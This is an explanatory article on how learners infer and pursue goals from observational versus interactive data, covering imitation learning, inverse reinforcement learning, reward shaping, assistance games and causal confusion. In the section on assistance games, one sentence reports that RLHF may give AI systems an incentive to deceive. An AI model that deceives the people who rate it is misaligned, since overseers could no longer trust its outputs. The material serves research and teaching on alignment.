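# Learning goals by watching and by acting: observational versus interactive data

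## What separates observational from interactive data?

People, animals and machine-learning systems can learn about goals from both observational and interactive data. Observational data are records of what others did or wrote, which the learner's actions did not affect. In interactive data, the learner acts and what comes next depends on what it did. The distinction appears in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert, in the training of language models (the systems behind chatbots), and in the study of infants, who watch people for months before they can do much themselves.

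Someone who wants to know what a particular cook is trying to achieve can read her recipes, watch her in the kitchen, or cook for her. Watching can reveal things she would never write down, such as that she throws out any broth that has boiled. Someone who serves her soup may see her reach for the salt. This is a contingent response, meaning that its timing or content depends on what the learner has just done. A reader can get through hundreds of dishes in the time one dinner takes, but the learner has to serve her a soup to find out how she responds to a version she would never have made herself.

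### Two senses of learning a goal

"Learning a goal" can mean learning to attribute it or learning to pursue it. Attributing a goal means representing what another agent is trying to bring about, as when a visitor to a kitchen works out that the cook wants a perfectly clear broth. Pursuing a goal means choosing actions that tend to bring about an outcome and adjusting them when circumstances change, as when the visitor makes clear broth and skims it longer when the bones are fatty. Either can occur without the other. A restaurant critic can identify a chef's aims exactly and never cook, and a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without representing anyone's aims.

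Evidence that a learner can attribute goals to others therefore does not settle whether it pursues goals of its own, or vice versa. A language model that correctly explains why a character in a story lied has shown some ability to attribute goals. To learn whether the same model steers towards outcomes of its own, someone has to let it act and then change the circumstances. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite Jacob Andreas's argument that predicting text well requires modelling its writer's goals. They take this as a reason to think language models at least learn to model some aspects of agency, which falls short of acting as an agent.

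### What "interactive" bundles together

"Interactive" covers three features: the learner chooses the actions, the responses depend on those actions, and training then changes the learner based on the responses. Cooking for the cook week after week has all three, but other cases have only two. A chatbot whose developer has stopped training it still chooses its words and gets replies that depend on them, but the replies don't change its parameters. A weather forecaster chooses a forecast and learns from the outcome, but the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

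*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) identifies the key difference as the learner's ability to influence how the data form, which ranges from no control to total control. A passive learner who heard the answers to every question in English, in alphabetical order, would get the same information as one who asks questions, only much later. This claim concerns what information is available in principle, and whether a real learner with limited data ends up equally competent is an empirical question.

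### Policies, rewards and the stages of training

A policy is the rule, learned or given, by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. A reward is a number attached to an action or its result, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that its average reward rises. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain how a language model fits this scheme. The text so far is what the model observes, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is its action. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

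π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each token the model chooses joins the text from which it chooses the next one.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain train a model that suggests code edits for programmers to accept or reject. In their example, the model should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will follow the threshold without anyone stating it. This does not show whether the model also represents what the programmer wants. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate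 of the chance of acceptance, but they do not need to check this to use the reward.

On-policy data are produced by the learner's current policy; off-policy data come from anything else, including an earlier version of the learner. The training method behind the code suggestions needs on-policy data. Each update makes the existing samples off-policy, so the engineers have to give users the new version and collect data again, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Zhao and colleagues point out that this distinction differs from the one between offline and online learning. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, while online learning keeps adding data from new interactions. A laboratory that gathers new human demonstrations every morning has fresh data, but they are still off-policy because they record people's behaviour rather than the learner's.

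Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict large amounts of text. The model gets a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, and training then adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The passage does not depend on the model's predictions.

Post-training trains a model further to behave in chosen ways, and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts went into a model's training, describes this stage as the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, applied to pairs of prompts and responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions.

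Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people's judgements favour, usually through a reward model. The reward model is trained on people's judgements to score outputs in their place.

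In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes new responses, a reward model or a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scorer is a reward model, this stage is the second half of RLHF. A fixed rule might check whether a sum is right. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy that went into the open Olmo 3 models, describes separate computing jobs for the generator, which writes responses, and the trainer, which works out the updates.

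The Olmo 3 models went through these stages in this order, with some extra steps before fine-tuning. The order is a convention, since *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, also covers reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model.

Six kinds of training data compare as follows.

| Kind of data | Who chose the actions? | Did responses depend on the learner's actions? | Does training use responses to the learner's actions? |
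|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | The writers | No | No |
| Expert demonstrations | The expert | No, the world responded to the expert | No |
| Saved chats | A user and some earlier assistant | No, the two responded to each other | No |
| Fixed preference pairs | Whoever, or whatever model, wrote the two answers | No, the rater responded to those answers | No, it uses judgements of other answers |
| Fresh outputs scored by a reward model | The learner | Yes, as a score | Yes |
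| Live users | The learner | Yes, a person reacts and the exchange moves on | Only if the developer trains on the reactions |

Saved conversations are the easiest data to misclassify. They record an interaction, such as a user complaining and the assistant trying again, but they are observational for a model that only reads them. The model can learn how people react to the answers in the file but can't find out how they would have reacted to its own. A method's name doesn't reliably show which kind of data it uses. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method called "reinforcement learning from human interaction", but its experiments used real users' conversations as a fixed dataset. The paper contrasts this with an online loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, and predicts major gains from switching to such a loop.

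In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues run such a loop for a coding assistant. They turn users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. They use real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Learning from live users, unlike learning from a file of old chats, risks auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. If an apprentice cook oversalts everything for a year, the diners may come to like it, and their approval is then weaker evidence of what they wanted at the start.

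### Seeing the barometer fall, and pushing the needle

A learner who acts can also get evidence of a different kind. A drop in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and, soon after, brings a storm. The pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together although neither causes the other. Seeing the needle fall is therefore good evidence of a storm, but pushing it down with a finger is not. The push is an intervention, written do(A), which sets a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that an observed value carries information about its causes and their other effects, while an intervention overrides those causes. A value set by intervention is therefore no evidence about them. In the barometer example, P(storm | low needle) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(low needle)) equals P(storm).

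An action is not always an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match. The experimenter chooses freely, but the dial still correlates with storms. To break that link, the experimenter would have to set the dial using something like a random device. Expert demonstrations have the same problem, because experts act on what they perceive and the record may leave that out. Suppose a cook goes by smell to decide when to take a pan off the heat, and always picks up a towel first. A trainee who misses the smell and takes the towel as the signal is showing causal confusion, which is a learner's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

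Records can, however, contain other people's interventions. Statisticians call data observational when nobody intervened. Lampinen and colleagues argue that, in this sense, experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads them. They tested how much an agent can learn from such records. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a hidden pattern. An expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then made the best move for raising a named variable. The agent learned to imitate the expert from these records (behavioural cloning), and in all of them D had no effect on E. In the test patterns, D was the main way to influence E. When the agent was allowed to act, it ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward.

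Follow-up tests showed that the agent had to intervene at that point because observing was not enough. It had learned from the records how to investigate a new pattern, but it learned the facts about each one through its own actions. Although it was trained only on observational data, it also pursued a goal, in the sense of adjusting its actions to new circumstances. However, an explicit cue specified the goal each time, and the patterns were small and tidy.

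### Why the fair comparison is a yoked one

Suppose apprentices who make dishes for the cook learn more about her tastes than apprentices who watch her for an evening. Acting itself may have helped them, or they may have seen more useful dishes because they served the ones they were unsure about. A yoked control separates these explanations. It is a comparison learner that receives the same experience as an active learner but does not control it. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, a study of motor learning, explains how to interpret the result. If the yoked learners do as well as the active ones, the benefit came from a better sequence of experiences. If the active learners still do better, control itself contributed to their learning.

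Experiments with people give mixed results on whether acting teaches more than watching. In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018), participants dragged pucks around a simulated table to work out their masses and the forces between them. They judged more accurately than people who watched an undisturbed table, but only in some contexts more accurately than yoked participants, who watched replays of an active participant's session. Choosing their own tests can even make people learn less well. In an experiment by Markant and Gureckis that Bramley and colleagues describe, many people wrongly expected a rule to involve a single dimension, chose their tests accordingly, and did worse than people who saw a random selection of tests.

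Yoking can bias a comparison towards the active learner, whose tests fit their own hypotheses but may not fit their partner's. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tried to remove this bias. They asked 95 children aged 5 to 7 what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted each outcome before seeing it. The others saw predictions attributed to a fictitious child, which came from a statistical model matched to the watching child's own starting beliefs. Afterwards, children who had made their own predictions scored 91% and the others 81%. On new kinds of problem, the scores were 75% and 67%. These differences are small, and the gain from the first test to the second did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because both ended near the top of the scale. The active children could not influence the outcomes, so any advantage came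 from committing to a prediction.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one steered. Only the one that steered developed normal vision. Machines allow a stricter version of this experiment because two learners can be identical at the start. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts the experiment to Atari video games, which an active network plays while a passive twin trains on exactly the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the twin generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active network. Even a copy of a skilled player, with identical parameters, got rapidly worse in all but the easiest games when it continued training on the frozen original's play.

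Ostrovski and colleagues trace most of the failure to actions the active player rarely takes. The training data contain few examples of these actions, so the twin's network can overrate a bad one, and the twin then picks it when it plays. An active player with the same misjudgement would have tried the action, scored badly and corrected itself. Yoked children face a similar mismatch, because their experience responds to someone else's mistakes rather than their own. When 10 to 20% of the twin's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

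## How far does behaviour reveal the goal behind it?

An observer with a record of an expert's actions may also want to know what the expert was trying to achieve. The main formal method for inferring this is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and searches for the rewards under which that policy would be optimal. These rewards represent the goal attributed to the expert. A learner trained on them also comes to pursue that goal, even in situations where it never saw the expert act. Behavioural cloning copies the actions without inferring a goal, but it risks causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes something that correlates with the expert's actions for their cause.

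Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a basic difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of rewards fits the same policy. They considered environments with a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later count γ times as much. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem for rewards that attach to states. A policy π is optimal exactly when every action a satisfies

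(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value, which is the expert's expected total discounted reward from that state onward. The formula therefore compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with its expected value under a. Each comparison is a linear inequality, and together they define a region of possible rewards. The expert's behaviour in that environment gives no reason to prefer one reward in the region over another.

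### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent moves between a left room and a right room. In either room, a green button takes it to the other room and a red button leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the right room and 0 for each step it begins in the left, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its best policy is to press green on the left and red on the right. Starting on the right is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting on the left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

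An observer who knows the layout, and knows that rewards attach only to rooms, can apply the theorem. If the left room's reward is x and the right room's is y, the inequalities reduce to y ≥ x. Adding the same constant to both rewards, or multiplying both by a positive number, does not affect whether this holds. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and regard it as harmless, since the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives in different units. The inequality also allows x = y = 0. An agent that gets no reward anywhere has no reason to avoid any action, so no amount of watching can rule this case out.

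Potential-based shaping is a less innocent source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent can't influence that term, so its best actions stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling and shifting, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

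Setting Φ to 0 on the left and 10 on the right gives these rewards:

| Room and button | Next room | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, green | Right | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Left, red | Left | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Right, red | Right | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Right, green | Left | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

Green on the left and red on the right are still best. Waiting a step on the left delays the 9 and makes it worth 8.1. Leaving the right room brings a penalty of 9, and the 9 for returning later is again worth only 8.1. But the shaped reward is for going to the right room, and being there earns nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a related fault in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Rewards that people write or machines learn often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it.

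Now an electrician swaps the two buttons in the left room, so that red leads to the right room. Suppose the observer stored the shaped reward as a number for each room and button. An agent trained on those numbers will press green in the left room and stay there for ever, earning 9 a step for a discounted total of 90. If it starts in the right room, it will accept a loss of 9 to leave, because −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72 and staying earns nothing. This policy is the worst possible under the original reward.

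Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such numbers depend on the old layout. If the observer had kept the full formula, with the next room and the same γ, red on the left would now earn 9 and green nothing, so the best actions would again match. Their method instead lets the inferred reward depend only on the current state. If the environment has no randomness and meets a condition on its layout, and the true reward also depends only on the state, the method recovers that reward up to a constant. In tests where they changed how the environment worked, these rewards still led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. But the assumption that reward depends only on the current state would be wrong for a cook who cares how her broth got clear, unless the state includes a record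 of how she made it.

### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Demonstrations are one kind of evidence about a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of evidence cannot determine about a reward, even with unlimited data. The table gives the paper's main results for a single environment. In the table, a run is a complete sequence of states and actions.

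| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| An expert's optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions of an expert who errs less when errors cost more | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average |
| Error-prone comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
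| Error-prone comparisons of parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | At least rescaling and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Oddly, a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers run B to run A is

exp(βG_B) / (exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B))

where G is a run's total discounted reward and β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, someone who picks B 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than A, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. A perfect judge would always pick B, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. The advantage depends on people erring in just this way, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other patterns of error would not reveal the gap.

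Most of the ambiguities in the table are harmless if the learner only needs the best policy for the same environment, but a change of environment causes more serious problems. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the evidence consists of an expert's actions, the inferred reward can take arbitrary values wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. In the original pair of rooms, the agent never stayed in the left room after pressing green there, so its behaviour could not reveal the reward for that outcome.

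### When the expert may be irrational

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert chooses well or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. With no limits on the planner, every reward is consistent with π, because some planner turns it into π.

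The agent that heads for the right room may be competent and like that room, or it may hate the room and always pick the worst action by its own standards. The planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Swapping the buttons exposed the shaped reward, but it cannot distinguish these two agents because they press the same buttons in every layout.

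A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. Some absurd explanations are shorter than the right one. For example, a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π, paired with a reward of zero, needs little more than a description of π.

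Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a true account of a human being probably needs a much longer program, because it has to cover details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Their argument for the sign flip is stronger, since it requires only a programming language in which negation is short. Whatever policy the observer adopts, some reward that fits the evidence makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

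On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed a method for inferring planner and reward together. He agreed that nobody can tell the competent agent from the perverse one without additional assumptions. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Some researchers look for similar expectations in infants who watch others act.

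The most common assumption in machine learning is that better actions are more probable. This excludes the perverse agent, but it can lead an observer to mistake systematic errors for preferences. If a cook forgets the salt every time, an observer who allows only for random slips will infer that she dislikes salt. A less rigid approach starts with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjusts that model to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.

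What people say is also evidence of their goals. A cook who writes that she wants her broth clear has stated a goal that still applies in a different kitchen. Her statement also separates the end from the means, so a reader can infer that she would stop skimming if a filter worked better. But it helps only a reader who assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer treats writing as one more action, and a perverse cook who wanted cloudy broth would write the same sentence. Their paper also cites evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

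### Choosing where to watch

An observer who trusts the expert to choose well can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by changing the expert's surroundings. The data are then interactive, because the expert's behaviour depends on what the observer set up. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. After the observer moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it does value y. In another layout, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

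With complete control over the layout, the observer can run a tournament. It pairs up the states and, in each state, gives the agent one button to stay and another to switch to the paired state. The agent's choice reveals which of the two has the higher reward, and repeating this finds the best and worst states. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and varies the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The observer can test all the states at once, so this procedure needs about 21 layouts to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the scale.

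Real observers have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

The observer can sometimes rely on variation it did not arrange. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching several experts with the same reward identifies that reward up to a constant. In this setting, one expert in one environment is never enough. At least two experts have to act in sufficiently different environments, for example with different friction or heavier objects. Records of people pursuing the same goal in many circumstances could therefore supply the variation that a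 single record lacks. Choosing the environment helps when such records are missing or the expert's time is expensive. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this case.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the learner act. A person faces a series of tasks, each with its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. She also brings the same unknown concerns to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and acts on the sum of the known reward and these concerns. If the learner can set the tasks, it can measure the concerns by offering her a choice between staying in a state and moving to a reference state, then raising or lowering the known reward until she switches. Each demonstration halves the uncertainty about every state at once, so ten of them narrow a range from −1 to 1 down to a width of about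 0.002. The known rewards also fix the scale, so the only remaining ambiguity is an added constant.

Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks. In this version it proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only when the proposal is bad enough to surprise her. The learner keeps a region of candidate rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and discards about half the region after each surprise. With d unknown reward values and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ten values and a tolerance of 0.1, this worst-case bound is about 1,065, and no real person would give that many demonstrations. If the tasks don't vary, the learner may never identify the reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy the first demonstration each time the same task returns.

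### Helping and asking

These methods treat the person as a demonstrator who ignores the learner. In an assistance game, the two work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The human can therefore act to inform the robot, and the robot can act to find out more. The robot pursues the human's goal while still working out what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games remove an incentive for deception present in RLHF.

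The robot should ask a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption. Suppose it is 60% sure that the cook wants clear soup and 40% sure that she wants thick soup. The right soup scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and interrupting her subtracts 0.1. Guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.9, so it should ask. At 95% certainty, guessing scores 0.95 on average, so it should go ahead without asking. If both soups start with roasted bones, it can roast the bones first, and it may learn the answer in the meantime by seeing her reach for a sieve. A learner that estimates the reward in one stage and acts on it in another has no reason to time its questions like this. Shah and colleagues drew this contrast between assistance and reward learning in 2020.

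Assistance games do not remove the ambiguities by themselves. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a single environment, so the human's actions still fit many rewards. They suggest combining the game with a variety of tasks. Scale is another difficulty. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds, with tasks such as collecting lemons and about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400. If all of these were equally likely, identifying the right one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same person and assistant play repeatedly. They measure success against the best joint policies in hindsight and allow the person's preferences to change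 from round to round.

Each answer to a comparison carries little information, so *Learning Preferences* (2022) has a robot choose the comparisons it expects to learn most from. The answer to an open question can carry much more. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2023) have a language model interview the user with free-form questions and then use the answers to make decisions for the user. Someone who writes a prompt has to think of every relevant preference unaided, and people lack the self-knowledge to do this well. Li and colleagues found that the interviews overcame many of the weaknesses of prompts and labelled examples.

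Asking questions can resolve ambiguities that watching leaves open, because we can ask about situations that never arose. Asking the cook whether she would still skim a broth that a filter had already cleared shows whether she values skimming itself or only the clear broth, the distinction that the shaped reward got wrong. Asking how much longer she would wait for a clearer broth shows how strongly she cares about clarity. Her answers still leave the reward's added constant and units undetermined, but this does no harm. We also have to assume that she answers sincerely, and any further question meant to test this would rely on the same assumption.

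A person's sincere answer about her preferences can mislead if she doesn't yet know what she likes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) that inferring preferences from choices can also fail when people are still learning what they want. They study a robot that helps such a person choose repeatedly between options. For example, a diner's first few orders at a new restaurant partly reflect curiosity. If she is asked about a soup she has never tasted, she can only predict whether she would like it, so her reaction to a spoonful would be better evidence.

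## Why can a good imitator fail once it acts?

Developers usually test a policy trained by behavioural cloning on demonstrations held out from training. A policy can score almost perfectly on this test and still fail when it acts, because the demonstrations cover only situations the expert encountered. Sometimes the cause is compounding error, where a small mistake leads the policy into an unfamiliar situation and it makes more mistakes there. Sometimes it is causal confusion, as with the trainee cook who mistook the towel for the signal.

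### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a policy π departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Then

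J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. With an error of 0.01 per step over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which means failure at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the expected number would be Tε, or 1.

If a car leaves the road with probability 0.01 at each step, and can't get back because the expert never showed it how, it spends an average of about 0.5 steps off the road in a 10-step drive and about 37 in a 100-step drive. Making the drive ten times as long therefore multiplies the average time off the road by about 70.

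Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to imitate the recording.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert states what she would have done in each situation the policy reached.
4. These answers join all the earlier data, and training on the whole set produces a new policy.
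5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The data are now interactive, since the learner's actions determine which situations the expert has to judge. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a driver can steer back at once, u is about 1, and the same error rate over 100 steps gives a bound of about 1. When a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. The two values of ε also measure errors in different situations, and accuracy may be harder to achieve in the messy situations a policy gets itself into than in the expert's tidy ones. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering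 in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it outperformed earlier methods.

A learner that has only recordings can sometimes avoid quadratic growth too. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra ask how many demonstrations cloning needs, instead of taking the error per step as given. They study training with the logarithmic loss, also used to pretrain language models, which is log(1/p) when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. Their argument considers whole runs. A run in which the policy matches the expert throughout loses no reward, and any other run loses at most T, one for each step. If the policy departs from the expert in 1% of 100-step runs, the average lost reward is at most 1.

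The number of demonstrations needed to reach that 1% does not grow with T if the expert never acts at random and the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T, and querying the expert cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions. If the expert acts partly at random, the growth can be quadratic again. Foster and colleagues still expect cloning to be unstable in some practical cases, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain why.

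### The brake light

More data of the same kind may not help much if a policy has learned to rely on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

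Such a policy can pass a test on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including four stops during which the driver brakes for 50 frames each, and the light comes on one frame after she starts braking and goes off one frame after she releases the brake. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong on the first frame of each stop and on the first frame after it, which is 8 errors in 1,000 frames, or 0.8%. But if this policy starts driving with the light off, it will never brake, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light stays off until it brakes.

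In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action confound the relationship between the brake light and the driver's current braking. A pedestrian in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the braking are therefore correlated, although the light doesn't influence the driver. P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when someone turns on the light from outside, is no higher than P(brake). A learner that starts driving changes what the light depends on, so it needs to know how the driver would respond to such an intervention.

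De Haan and colleagues tested this in simulation on a weak car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games (*Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*). In one condition, the policy could see the expert's previous action, which appeared as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. In the other, random noise replaced the previous action or, in the Atari games, the screen was left unaltered. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Without the previous action, the policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they needed many more demonstrations or failed completely, even though their error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero. In *Pong*, the policy that saw the previous action played worse than the one that didn't, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

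For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some policies also received a history of the car's positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
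| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding history improved the policy's predictions but made its driving worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The result fits their account, but Wang and colleagues did not test which cues the policy used, and the collision counts vary widely.

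### Trying out the possible causes

If the state has n variables and each may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act on all of them. In each training example, they pick a graph at random, set the variables it leaves out to zero, and give the network the graph as an input. The trained policy can then act as if any chosen set of variables were the true causes, but interaction is needed to find out which set is right.

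To choose among the candidate policies, the developers can run the mixture of policies, find the states in which the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what she would do there. A good state to ask about would be one where the brake light is on but the road ahead is empty. They can instead let the candidates act for whole episodes and compare their total rewards. Neither approach tests every graph. *Pong* had 30 variables, which gives over a billion graphs, so the method estimates a separate weight for each variable and favours graphs whose variables have led to good results.

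On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and brought scores close to those of policies that had never seen the previous action. This took tens of episodes, while a leading alternative needed about 1,500 on Hopper. Trial runs also removed the handicap in *Pong* and *UpNDown* and reduced it in *Enduro*. Querying an expert closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games.

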